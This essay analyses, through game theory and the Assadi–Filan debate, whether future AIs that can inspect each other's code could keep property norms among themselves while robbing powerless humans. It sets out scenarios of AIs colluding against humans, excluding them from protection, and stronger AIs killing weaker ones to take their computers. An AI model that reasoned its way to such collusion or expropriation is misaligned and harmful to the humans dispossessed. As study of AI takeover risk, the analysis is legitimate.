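# Can agents that read each other's code protect one another and exclude the powerless?

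## The question and the games it rests on

A group can protect its members from one another while offering nothing to outsiders. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives conditions under which such an arrangement lasts. These conditions matter to writers on the risks of artificial intelligence because future AI systems may own property, trade and make agreements when humans have become too weak to affect any of these systems. Whether the AIs would then protect humans as they protect each other depends on their incentives as well as any goodwill they have.

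In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, sketches an economy around the year 2100 in which AIs of several kinds do basically all the work. Humans own some land and some companies, live on the proceeds, and buy what the AIs make. The AIs own property too. Suppose they respect each other's holdings, and that humans can no longer reward or punish anyone, because no AI needs their labour and no AI would suffer if they resisted. (Assadi doubts that human resistance would be harmless, since insurgents have often hurt much stronger opponents, but the case stipulates it.) Humans are then a powerless party, one that can neither reward nor harm the others enough to change what is in their interest to do. Could the AIs keep the rule against theft among themselves and drop it for humans?

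Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, expects that they would not, because each AI would fear becoming the next target. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, takes the opposing view that AIs could inspect one another's minds, trust one another on that basis, and leave humans out.

Both sides are discussing a world with several powerful AIs. A single dominant AI would have no peers to fear, so it would not need a rule. *If Anyone Builds It* treats it as a real possibility that one AI will dominate or that several will merge into one successor. It assumes an "AI civilization" only for the sake of argument.

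### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists usually credit this game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who ran an experiment with it at the Rand Corporation in early 1950. Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other. In the version below, two AIs, A and B, each choose between leaving the other's property alone ("cooperate") and taking it ("defect"). In each cell, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

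| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that it gives A a higher payoff whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out, the same dilemma arises with any four payoffs that rank in this order, from highest to lowest: temptation (here 3), reward (2), punishment (1), and the payoff of a lone cooperator (0).

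These payoffs can be read as each AI starting with 1, losing 1 (the value of the loot it forgoes) if it leaves the other alone, and gaining 2 if the other leaves it alone. If a powerless human replaces B, the human's restraint is worth nothing to A, because A had nothing to fear from the human. A gets 1 by taking and 0 by leaving the human alone, whatever the human does. A's incentive to take is as large as it was with B, but A no longer gains anything from mutual restraint.

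Salib and Goldstein (2026) analyse a different situation in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They model humans and AIs under today's law as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side's dominant strategy is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though the conflict would badly harm both sides. As a remedy, they propose giving AIs basic private-law rights, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property. As Assadi points out, the proposal assumes that AIs will still want to buy human labour. In the case of 2100 they do not, and the only remaining Prisoner's Dilemma is between the AIs themselves.

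### Coordination games

Some problems involve no temptation. Two people want to have dinner together, and each must choose between two restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's. Neither cares which, so long as they meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the payoffs as follows.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
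| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a pure coordination game. The players' interests coincide completely, and they fail only if they choose differently. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is another example. Neither player has a dominant strategy, since each player's best choice is whatever the other chooses. Players therefore cannot decide by reasoning about their own payoffs alone. Each needs a reason to expect the other to go to a particular place.

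The philosopher David Lewis built his account of convention on games like this. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, where a different one would have served if everyone had expected it. David Hume had earlier explained property similarly, as a convention that lets everyone peacefully keep what they have acquired.

### Nash equilibrium

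We can analyze both games by finding their Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the idea for games with any number of players. To find the equilibria, we check each outcome to see whether any player would gain by switching alone.

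| Outcome | Who gains by switching alone? | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: both cooperate (2, 2) | Either player, from 2 to 3 | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: one defects (3, 0) | The cooperator, from 0 to 1 | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: both defect (1, 1) | Nobody; a switch brings 0 | Yes |
| Restaurants: same place (1, 1) | Nobody; a switch brings 0 | Yes, at either place |
| Restaurants: different places (0, 0) | Either player, from 0 to 1 | No |

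The Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium, which both players dislike. The restaurant game has two, and the equilibrium test doesn't favor either. An equilibrium also doesn't have to be the best one available. If dinner at Luigi's were worth 2 to each player and dinner at Fabio's only 1, two people who each expected the other to go to Fabio's would still go there, because a player who switched alone would get 0.

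The theory in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes that each participant acts independently, "without collaboration or communication with any of the others." Agents that can read each other's decision procedures before they act do not meet this assumption.

### The two problems of a norm

A norm is a shared rule of conduct that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an influential approach that treats norms as equilibria of games. Some norms solve coordination games, others sustain cooperation in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a norm against theft has to do both.

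Agents must first have an incentive to obey, which here means to cooperate. They have none in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but repetition can change that, as Nash noted in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. Suppose that after every round there is a fixed 80 percent chance that A and B will meet again, and that each follows a strategy called "grim": cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. The expected number of rounds is five, counting the present one. If A keeps cooperating, it expects 2 in each round, or 10 in total. If A defects now, it gets 3 in this round and then 1 in each of the four further rounds it can expect, or 7 in total, so it does better by cooperating. With these payoffs, defecting becomes the better choice only when the chance of another round drops below one half, because the immediate gain then exceeds the expected loss in later rounds.

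Grim works because B can make A worse off later. A powerless human who played Grim would accomplish nothing, since the human's defection takes nothing from A.

A rule protecting humans can still hold, because other AIs can punish breaches of it. Suppose A can seize some human property, once, for a gain of 1, and B treats theft from humans as a breach like any other, answering it by defecting from then on. A gains 1 now, or 2 if it also robs B in the same round, but loses 1 in each of the four further rounds it can expect, so the seizure leaves it worse off. Suppose instead that A and B both regard humans as outside the rule. A then takes the property, B keeps cooperating, and A gains 1 and loses nothing. Each arrangement is an equilibrium, because given what the other AI treats as a breach, neither AI gains by departing from the rule on its own.

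So the AIs must also agree on which norm to obey. Both may be prepared to punish theft but differ over what counts as theft. If B punishes a seizure that A thought the rule allowed, their cooperation breaks down even though neither meant to cheat. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast find the same two problems in legal order, where people need a reason to punish and must agree on what to punish. They show that a community can deter wrongdoing through collective punishment, without a central enforcer, provided that some institution supplies a common logic for classifying acts as wrongful or not.

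Most of the dispute over humans and AIs concerns this second job. Assadi thinks that the security of property in general is a focal point, an option that people expect each other to choose because it stands out, and that a rule excluding humans would lack that advantage.

### The argument in five premises

The reply to Assadi relies on abilities that AIs may have and humans lack. It proposes a conditional commitment, a binding policy that makes one agent's action depend on another agent's policy. The commitment includes a protection clause, which specifies who is protected.

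1. Powerful agents need protection from one another.
2. They can inspect each other's decision procedures and bind themselves to a policy.
3. They can write the protection clause so that it covers agents who reciprocate and leaves humans out.
4. The clause holds because every member can read it, so the line it draws does not have to be obvious.
5. Excluding humans therefore tells no member that it is next.

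The conclusion is that powerful AIs can keep a stable rule of protecting one another while taking what humans own, and the fear of being the next target gives them no reason to refrain.

The conclusion describes a discriminating norm, a rule that protects some parties but not others. This conclusion is about what AIs could do and what would fail to deter them, so an AI might still spare humans because it cared about them.

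Assadi accepts and relies on the first premise, because an AI with nothing to fear from its peers would have no use for a property system. The second premise comes from *If Anyone Builds It*, where AIs check one another's honesty by direct inspection, redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly build a third AI that both sides trust. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, gives the theoretical reason why inspection might matter. Defection is dominant in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when the players cannot inspect each other, but two programs that read each other's source code can cooperate and still be safe from exploitation.

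*If Anyone Builds It* illustrates the third premise with two imagined AIs that agree to leave each other's things alone and see no need to add that most of the Earth belongs to humans. The essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* describes the incentive. An AI that wants only paperclips cooperates with agents whose choices depend on its own, because it gets more paperclips that way. It defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, since the rock will do the same thing either way. The essay allows an exception where the AI mostly expects to meet agents who would hold its treatment of the rock against it. When Filan asks why people who want their own lives respected still kill animals, even Assadi answers that with animals "the element of reciprocity is missing."

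If Anyone Builds It suggests that an AI that can inspect another's mind may not have to guess whether the other will steal from it. Premise 4 goes a step beyond what the source states outright, to the kind of rule such AIs could adopt. A rule that depends on guesswork has to be simple enough for everyone to make the same guess. If AIs no longer have to guess, their rule could be as complicated as they liked. The same source illustrates the last premise with the example of a man taking eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody who sees him concludes that he is a thief. AIs could likewise respect AI property and ignore human property "without any tension or contradiction."

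The premises can fail separately. AIs might read each other's code perfectly and still disagree about which clause to adopt, or they might adopt one that later stops constraining them as some grow more powerful than the rest. The table lists the sections that test each premise.

| Premise | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| 1. Need for protection | Why excluding one group can threaten the rest; Whether commitments last when power shifts |
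| 2. Inspection and binding | How agents that read each other's code can bind themselves; What inspecting another agent can establish |
| 3. A clause without humans | Whom a conditional commitment protects |
| 4. No need for an obvious line | How a shared, obvious line holds a norm in place; How agents settle on one commitment among many |
| 5. No member is next | Why excluding one group can threaten the rest; Whether commitments last when power shifts |

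## How a shared, obvious line holds a norm in place

Assadi argues that general property rights are a focal point and that a rule leaving out humans is not. Whether this is true depends on what makes an option stand out and how standing out helps a norm survive.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He had asked people where and when they would go if they had to meet a stranger in New York the next day and could not communicate beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many of his students leaned toward noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. The clock was their focal point, although nobody had arranged it. In another of Schelling's problems, two parachutists land in different places with maps of the area and have to find each other. Seven of his eight respondents chose the bridge on the map,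 as Brian Colwell reports in a blog post on the experiment.

What stands out depends on who is choosing. Schelling told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that he first asked the New York question at Yale in the 1950s. Most New England students then went to single-sex colleges, and couples met in New York, where their trains all arrived at Grand Central. Students he asked in later years almost never chose Grand Central.

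David Friedman's *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994) illustrates the same dependence with a game in which two people win a prize if they separately pick the same number from a list: 2, 5, 9, 25, 69, 73, 82, 96, 100, 126, 150. Two mathematicians will probably pick 2, the only even prime, while other people are likely to pick 100. The players need a shared classification that leaves exactly one number, so "prime" wouldn't work here, because the list has three primes. Friedman adds that people can win only because they use few classifications, since a mind of sufficient scope would find every number unique. AIs that notice far more patterns than humans may therefore find lines that are obvious to humans less obvious, unless they also know which patterns the other AIs attend to.

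People often match each other's choices at high rates in experiments on pure coordination games, such as those in *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994). They do worse when they disagree about which outcome is best. Schelling expected players with opposed interests to settle for whatever stood out, because any agreement was better than none. But in some two-by-two games that Crawford and colleagues reported in 2008, a payoff difference of only two percent pushed coordination below the rate expected from random choice. AIs choosing a property norm could have far more at stake, since a rule excluding humans would hurt an AI with human customers and enrich one that wanted their land. But the AIs could talk first, so they may have a better chance of agreeing than people who must guess.

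### Property as a focal point

A line that stands out can help a norm in three ways. It helps people settle on one norm out of the many they could have chosen. When someone crosses it, each witness can recognise the breach and be confident that the others do too. And it is hard to move a little at a time, because no nearby line stands out as the next place to stop.

Friedman uses these effects to explain property without assuming law or shared morality. He begins with two neighbouring farmers who can injure or steal from each other. Both would gain by agreeing on who owns what, but each wants the larger share and will claim to accept nothing less, so neither believes the other. If they are about equally strong and a stream runs between their farms, they will probably settle on the stream as the boundary. A slightly stronger farmer might still ask for a small tribute. The other can credibly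 refuse, even if fighting would hurt him more than paying, because once he conceded one tribute he would have no natural point at which to refuse the next.

Agreements create further focal points. Suppose one farmer cuts down a tree for the other in return for a promised bushel of apples, but the other then keeps the apples. The woodcutter could have threatened the orchard at any time, but the threat is more believable now because it would enforce their agreement, whereas before it would have been extortion. Friedman describes the laws and customs of civil society as an elaborate network of such points.

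Assadi's argument depends on this resistance to small changes. Friedman gives an example close to Assadi's case in a later essay, *a positive account of rights*. He asks why Britain sent a fleet to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina in 1982, when moving the inhabitants to England and supporting them for life would have been much cheaper. He answers that "defend our boundaries" was a focal point and "defend our boundaries except when Argentina invades the Falklands" was not. "Respect property, except the property of humans" has the same form as the second rule.

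An exception to a norm can still be stable if people recognise its boundary as readily as they recognise the rule. Most people would fight a burglar but pay a tax collector. Friedman, who considers the two morally equivalent, defines a government as an institution against which people have dropped the commitments that defend their rights against everyone else. The arrangement lasts because people can tell a tax collector from a burglar and expect their neighbours to treat the two differently.

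Friedman's account also offers little to anyone who cannot fight. In his account, a person's rights are whatever that person or others are successfully committed to defend. A farmer too weak to do an attacker serious harm cannot refuse tribute, and powerless humans would have to rely on AIs that had committed themselves to defending human property. Friedman's example of nineteenth-century whaling shows how narrow a working norm can be. Any two captains gained by agreeing in advance on who owned a whale that one ship harpooned and another brought in, so whalers had efficient rules for that. A limit on the total catch would have helped only if almost everyone obeyed it. No such norm arose, and the whalers hunted one species after another nearly to extinction.

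### Why joint punishment needs a yes-or-no fact

Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018), in *Why norms are categorical*, ask why so many norms depend on a category when people care about a quantity. Governments have a norm against chemical weapons, even when an attack kills few people, but find it harder to sustain one against killing large numbers of civilians. Human rights depend on belonging to the human species, so a chimpanzee does not gain them by being more intelligent than a young child.

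The paper's explanation starts from the fact that punishers often need others to join them. For example, two governments learn of a possible atrocity, and each decides separately whether to impose sanctions. Neither wants to act alone. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a government has the following payoffs.

| | The other sanctions | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **It sanctions** | 4 | 0 |
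| **It does not** | 2 | 4 |

With these numbers, a government does better by sanctioning only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to sanction. Now suppose the norm is to sanction any ruler who kills more than 1 percent of the country's civilians. Each government makes its own estimate of that share, which can be wrong by up to 0.1 percentage points in either direction, and all death tolls in the relevant range are equally likely. The norm then fails step by step.

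1. One government's estimate comes out at almost exactly 1 percent. The other's estimate is as likely to be below 1 percent as above it, so the first government puts the chance of joint action at one half.
2. Sanctioning is then worth 2 on average (half of 4 plus half of 0), and holding back is worth 3 (half of 2 plus half of 4). The government holds back.
3. It also holds back at estimates slightly above 1 percent. Its confidence in the other reaches two-thirds only at about 1.04 percent, so that becomes its real threshold.
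4. The other government can follow this reasoning. If its partner acts only above 1.04 percent, its own best threshold is about 1.07 percent, and the partner must then adjust again. After 28 such adjustments the threshold has passed 2 percent, and it keeps rising until neither government sanctions anything.

This is unravelling, the step-by-step collapse of a norm. If the governments minded acting alone less and would sanction at a chance below one half, the threshold would fall until they sanctioned everything. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated a population in which everyone began with the same low threshold, more successful strategies spread, and a few members tried other thresholds. When members lost a lot by acting alone, the average threshold rose until nobody sanctioned, and the average of 500 runs showed the same rise.

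A norm against chemical weapons avoids this. Suppose 20 percent of suspected attacks are real, and each government's test for residue is wrong 5 percent of the time. A government with a positive test can be 79 percent sure that the other government's test was also positive. That is above two-thirds, so it sanctions. After a negative test, the chance that the other's was positive is 6 percent, so it does nothing. Because neither result leaves a government near even odds, the norm holds even though the tests are imperfect.

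Governments cannot get the same benefit by announcing that "above 1 percent" is now a yes-or-no matter. Each would still know its own estimate, and would hesitate if it was 1.01 percent rather than 5 percent. A coarser scale does help. With ten possible levels of harm and an error of one level, Hoffman and colleagues find that a threshold can last if a punisher requires between 33 and 67 percent confidence. With twenty levels and an error of two, the range narrows to 40–60 percent.

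This account rests on a proof, some simulations and historical cases that fit it. Hoffman and colleagues accept that categories are also easier to notice and communicate, which must explain some of the pattern. They doubt this explains everything, because categorical norms persist even when the stakes are high and the parties deliberate carefully.

For AIs, the exceptions matter as much as the main result. A threshold norm can last if witnesses observe the quantity without error, can commit in advance to acting, or can credibly pool what they know. France and the United States could enforce a limit on civilian deaths if they bound themselves to review all the estimates together at the United Nations. Harvard students could have a norm of wearing flip-flops only when the large public thermometer over Harvard Square shows at least 95 degrees. AIs able to read each other's code might meet several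 of these conditions. They might then be able to do without the obvious lines that agents need when they must guess about each other, though they might still need a focal point to choose among possible commitments.

### Is "AIs versus humans" an obvious line?

A categorical norm can exclude some people. Hoffman and colleagues' examples include racial segregation in the American South, where the rules applied according to ancestry, under the "one drop" rule, rather than shade of skin. AIs that did need an obvious line could use the one between themselves and humans.

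Assadi considers three focal points that might replace general property rights: property for a single superintelligence only, property for entities with superhuman skill at coordination, and property for AIs because they are AIs. He says his argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to one of these. Skill at coordination comes in degrees, so a norm based on it would have the same weakness as any threshold. Assadi also thinks such a norm would be hard to use among many kinds of AI with different levels of skill. Whether something is an AI looks more like a yes-or-no question, so property for AIs alone is the most serious rival to general property rights in a world with several powerful AIs.

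Assadi doubts that AIs would divide the world into AIs and humans. He argues that most natural divisions among people do not lead to war, and he sees no reason for this split when mixed human-AI coalitions could form instead. Once humans were more fully obsolete, the competing coalitions might consist entirely of AIs. He expects AIs to join the economy gradually, because their skills are so uneven, and to work alongside humans inside organisations for a long time. He also does not find today's AI systems culturally alien. But he concedes that if humans deny AIs rights, the line between them becomes salient, as the line between slave and free did in revolts that ended in indiscriminate killing. In the Third Servile War, slaves crucified captured Roman citizens, and in 1804 Haiti's first emperor, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of all the French in the country.

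Race-based slavery is also the main reply to him. Slaveholders in the American South bought land, borrowed money and sued each other over contracts under the same law that made other people their property. One group's ownership was secure for generations while another group was completely excluded. Skin colour varies continuously and many people were of mixed descent, so there was no sharp natural line between the groups. Law and custom supplied a rule for classifying people, and the line became obvious once everyone used that rule.

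The example of slaveholders shows that such a line can hold, but not whether AIs would draw one. Slaveholders inherited their line, along with courts and legislatures that maintained it. They also lived off the labour of the people they excluded, while the AIs of 2100 would want only what humans owned. If AIs develop under a legal system that protects human owners, the established line includes humans, and an AI that prefers a different line has to persuade its peers to switch together. If the law has treated AIs as a separate class from the start, AIs that want to exclude humans can use that existing distinction and need much less persuasion to coordinate.

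Borderline cases would make the line between humans and AIs harder to apply. An upload, a person whose brain has been copied into software, is human by history but resembles an AI in what it runs on. A company might have human shareholders, AI managers and an AI lender with a claim on its factories, so that robbing its human owners would also hurt the lender. Suppose AIs punish theft from AIs and ignore theft from humans, so a witness to a theft has to decide which kind it was. Suppose also, as in the chemical weapons example, that one seizure in five is a breach, here meaning that the victim is an AI. If two witnesses each misjudge 5 percent of cases, independently of each other, one who sees a breach can be 79 percent sure that the other sees it too. If they misjudge 10 percent, that confidence falls to 65 percent, just under the two-thirds a witness needs in order to punish. The witnesses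 then stop punishing thefts from AIs as well, and the AIs lose the protection they wanted for themselves.

AIs could reduce such errors by keeping a public register of protected owners, or by adopting a crude rule that any AI stake in a company protects the whole company. General property rights have hard cases too. Assadi notes that property in the Roman Republic differed from property in Song China, and people settle disputed claims with the help of law, not because the answer is obvious. The inclusive rule has the advantage that existing institutions decide such cases, but that advantage would shrink if AIs built their own. The line between humans and AIs is clear enough to use in an economy where the two have separate property and separate legal status, but it is a poor choice where their holdings are thoroughly mixed.

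### Schelling goodness

Even a usable line could lose to a simpler rule that more agents would think of. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2026) argues that some moral verdicts are focal points for almost any intelligent being. He imagines asking each member of a population a moral question separately, when all of them know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. An act is Schelling-good for that population if the most common answer is "good". Critch's widest population is all plausible intelligent civilizations, which share no landmarks or history and would have to rely on very general reasoning. Their verdicts assume that other things are equal, so "stealing is bad" means that theft counts against a plan, even when something else outweighs it.

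Critch argues that a civilization is likely to develop norms against stealing, because anything with plans and resources needs some of those resources to stay where it put them. He adds that a civilization that openly endorsed stealing would devote a lot of resources to guarding everything from everyone, and that stories in which it prospers tend to be contrived. Diverse minds could easily notice this contrast and expect each other to notice it, so each would expect "bad" to be the most common answer. Critch thinks a larger population strengthens the effect, because each member grows more confident of the most common answer, so more of them risk giving it, which raises everyone's confidence again.

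A reader objected that Critch had treated stealing from the in-group and stealing from the out-group as one question. Civilizations that rob outsiders would agree that the first is bad, but would expect the answer about the second to be "good". Critch replied that groups are themselves members of a larger system, which can flourish through trade or perish through internal strife, so theft between groups is theft within that larger system. A norm that works at every level should also be common among the largest civilizations, which carry the most weight in his imagined vote. He conceded that some human groups give the answer the reader described. He also suspected that, if forced to say which kind of theft was better, the wider population might choose theft from the out-group.

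The answer from scale is persuasive for groups that can trade with or fight each other, but much weaker for a powerless party, because robbing people who cannot retaliate starts no war and may do the larger system very little harm. Another commenter expected norms of coordination to apply mainly between parties within a few orders of magnitude of each other in power. Critch's definition of stealing covers agents "capable of mutual coordination", which includes humans, but it leaves out stable predation and parasitism, where everyone already anticipates who will take what. If AIs took from humans regularly and predictably enough, they might therefore describe the practice as predation rather than stealing.

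Readers also questioned whether different minds would ask the same question. Wei Dai pointed out that he terminates his coding agents and reclaims their resources all the time. A civilization of agents that all served one central superintelligence might do the same, and stealing might never arise there as a moral issue. Critch expected people meeting a stranger in Paris to choose the Eiffel Tower, but a Parisian reader would have gone to the square in front of Notre-Dame. The reader tried the question on Google's Gemini model, which chose the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French. This was one informal trial, but it suggests that even the language of the question can change an AI's focal points.

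Critch accepts that beings may recognise a Schelling-good norm and still break it. He recalls communities where everyone would have said the shared verdict on premarital sex was "bad", but most people had it anyway. AIs could likewise agree that stealing is bad, expect each other to say so, and still take what humans own.

One commenter proposed that the shared verdict on exploiting beings with no effective power would be "good". Critch disagreed, because he thinks most beings would want a norm of mercy as a kind of insurance in case they became powerless themselves. He was less sure of this than of the verdict on stealing, and less sure still of how many civilizations live by such a norm. The insurance is worthwhile only to an AI that thinks it might one day need it.

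## Why excluding one group can threaten the rest

Even if AIs had a workable way to distinguish themselves from humans, they might be afraid to exclude humans from protection. An AI that helped rob humans would then have to live among AIs that had robbed property owners without being punished, and they might rob it next.

### Alaska and the obsolete AI

Assadi starts with Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all rights, and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi thinks the other states hold back partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mostly because all other Americans would wonder whether they were next. Even those who kept their property would suffer, because frightened people stop working and investing, which leaves less to buy. For example, a restaurant owner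 who expects to lose the business tomorrow may not bother to clean the floors.

Assadi cites Soviet Russia as evidence that this fear damages an economy. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade. In his AXRP interview, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, while Moscow and today's St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation cannot account for the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, so the damage might be much smaller if the victims were owners who produce nothing.

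Filan makes a similar objection about the humans of 2100. He also sees himself in much the same position as an Alaskan, whereas a highly capable AI has little reason to see itself in a human's position.

Assadi replies by imagining three grades of AI, called A, B and C in order of increasing capability. Humans are weaker than all of them, and all three grades work. If the stronger AIs rob the humans, the A AIs can see that they are now at the bottom. Filan answers that the AIs could divide everyone into useful and useless instead. The A AIs still do some of the work, so the others have a reason to keep them, and excluding the humans threatens nobody who contributes.

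But Assadi expects better models to replace the A AIs eventually. The A AIs would then be in the same position as the humans were, with savings but no longer useful, so a norm that lets the useful rob the useless would put them at risk too.

Barnett (2024) had already made this old-age argument in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. AIs also "get old" when newer generations make them obsolete, so they would prefer not to establish a norm of robbing the kind of agent they may become. Barnett compares humans to old people today, who are physically defenceless but whose wealth it would be unpopular to take. But Assadi does not want to rely on human retirees, because people have special norms about the old. Young people also love their parents and can be fairly sure of growing old themselves, while an AI might have no such attachment and be much less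 certain about its future.

The old-age argument is stronger the more precedent influences later generations of AIs. Suppose an AI would gain 10 from its share of the humans' property. It sees a 50 percent chance that it will become obsolete, with savings of 100 to lose. If robbing humans now makes its successors 40 percentage points more likely to rob it when it is obsolete, its expected loss is 20, so it should leave the humans alone. If the increase is only 10 points, the expected loss is 5, and it should join in. The successors might also rob obsolete AIs no matter how earlier generations had treated humans, in which case sparing humans would not protect the AI.

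Successors will care about the precedent only if they fear successors of their own. Filan suggests that AI progress might eventually stop, once designers have found every improvement that a given amount of matter allows. The last generation would then have no successors to fear and could rob the generation before it. That generation would expect this and gain nothing from setting a good example, so it would rob its own predecessors. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to humans. As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, uncertainty about the end can prevent this unravelling over time, provided that each generation thinks another is likely enough to follow.

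Assadi thinks obsolescence might continue even after basic science is finished, though he admits this is speculative. Fashions and ways of running companies would still change, and the AIs best at creating one year's fashions might not be the best at creating the next year's. He also asks why humans could not have upgrades too, if upgrades can keep AIs useful indefinitely. Filan expects upgrading humans to be harder, because engineers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade, while brains did not evolve to be.

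### A strike by the weaker AIs

Assadi argues that even AIs that are confident they will never become obsolete could lose by robbing humans, because they employ and trade with AIs that lack this confidence. In Filan's version, the smartest AIs make up 60 percent of the workforce, weaker AIs make up the other 40 percent, and humans do no work. If the smartest AIs rob the humans, the weaker ones may strike or refuse to work for the same wages.

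A small pay rise could be enough to make the robbery unprofitable. Suppose the economy produces 100 a year, the weaker AIs earn 40 of it, and seizing the humans' property would bring the smartest AIs another 5 a year. The robbery becomes unprofitable if the weaker AIs refuse to work without a raise of more than 12.5 percent. If the humans' property yielded 20 a year instead, the raise would have to be more than 50 percent. The threat of a strike therefore protects humans better when they own a small part of the economy, and Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually.

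Filan points out that the smartest AIs could kill the weaker ones as well and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors cannot copy themselves, so AIs may find conquest more tempting. Assadi replies that computers are easier to destroy than land, so weaker AIs that expected an attack could blow up their own data centre to leave nothing to steal. Filan thinks that owners would protect very valuable computers better, and the two leave the question open. Assadi also expects small models to remain the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work. If so, AIs that killed the current small models would just have to build more.

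The weaker AIs will strike only if they think they will be excluded next. If everyone understands that the rule excludes only humans, the weaker AIs have no reason to ask for higher wages. They would also have to act together, since the smartest AIs could replace a few strikers.

Fear that a norm will unravel deters AIs most before anyone has broken it. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of irrationally seizing something from humans. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one does it is 39 percent, and with 500 it is 92 percent. After the first seizure, the others have less reason to hold back, because the norm they wanted to preserve is already damaged. Assadi agrees that this could happen and finds it somewhat concerning. He hopes AIs would police one another, since each has an interest in stopping the first breach.

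None of this would restrain a single dominant AI, or a tightly coordinated society of AIs that no longer depended on the rest of the economy. Mainly for this reason, Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent even if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not.

### Animals and conquered peoples

Assadi's opponents can cite many historical cases in which the strong robbed the weak without losing their own security. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that humans did not respect the property rights of dodos or, until fairly recently, those of people from other cultures. It also describes an imaginary city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require humans to obey decisions that the mice make by running across a board. Humans would soon hold nearly all the real power there despite these laws. The essay *on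 owning galaxies* adds the example of the Spanish seizing Aztec gold. It accepts that AIs may recognise each other's property, but concludes that humans "wouldn't be parties to their agreements."

Assadi thinks people don't trade with most animals because they can't explain an offer to them. In an example he takes from the researcher Katja Grace, ants could clean the insides of pipes if anyone could explain the job and the wage to them. Humans can understand offers, but Filan suspects that AIs will have institutions as incomprehensible to humans as a joint-stock company is to ants. Assadi replies that a man selling ice cream on the beach doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure either, and Amazon doesn't rob him. People can take part in whatever level of commerce they understand, provided both sides began in the same property system. But the ice cream seller has courts and police that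 would act against Amazon on his behalf, while humans in 2100 would have such help only if the AIs chose to provide it.

Filan also argues that if the fear of precedent worked as Assadi says, people would spare pigs, in case their treatment of pigs gave AIs a reason to treat humans the same way. Assadi answers that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know from the start that more capable AIs are coming. He adds that the argument may be a reason for him to become a vegetarian again. But Filan has the impression that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, even though they have thought about powerful future AIs more than almost anyone. They may doubt that AIs would care how humans treated pigs, but AIs could have the same doubt about their own successors.

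Assadi argues that human conquerors have rarely taken everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its lands. The rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948, after the British had left India. By his account, the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese they had conquered and turn the country into pasture, until Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the population instead.

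These examples support Filan's view at least as much as Assadi's. The Spanish kept the Aztec royals because people already obeyed them, and the Mongols spared farmers who could pay taxes. Both conquerors left alone people they could use, and Filan expects AIs to decide whom to spare on the same basis.

Assadi's best example of a costly expropriation is the removal of the Cherokee. Thomas Jefferson had pressed Native Americans to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and the United States could acquire the rest. Many Cherokee did so, and adopted a government similar to the American one. Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties anyway and sent the Cherokee to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was irrational as well as unjust, because tribes further west learned that they could not trust American promises and fought harder. White landowners, however, did not conclude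 that their own titles were worthless, and many of them wanted the Cherokee land.

Assadi finds the colonisation of Tasmania the hardest example to dismiss. Settlers killed many of the island's people in the early nineteenth century and removed the survivors to a penal colony, where most of them died. He thinks the case of AIs and humans would differ because in Tasmania the gap in technology was enormous from the first meeting and the two peoples had never shared a property system. He expects AIs and humans to have shared one for a long time before the gap between them becomes so wide. Slavery in the American South is harder to answer this way, because both groups lived under the same law.

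### What a witness learns

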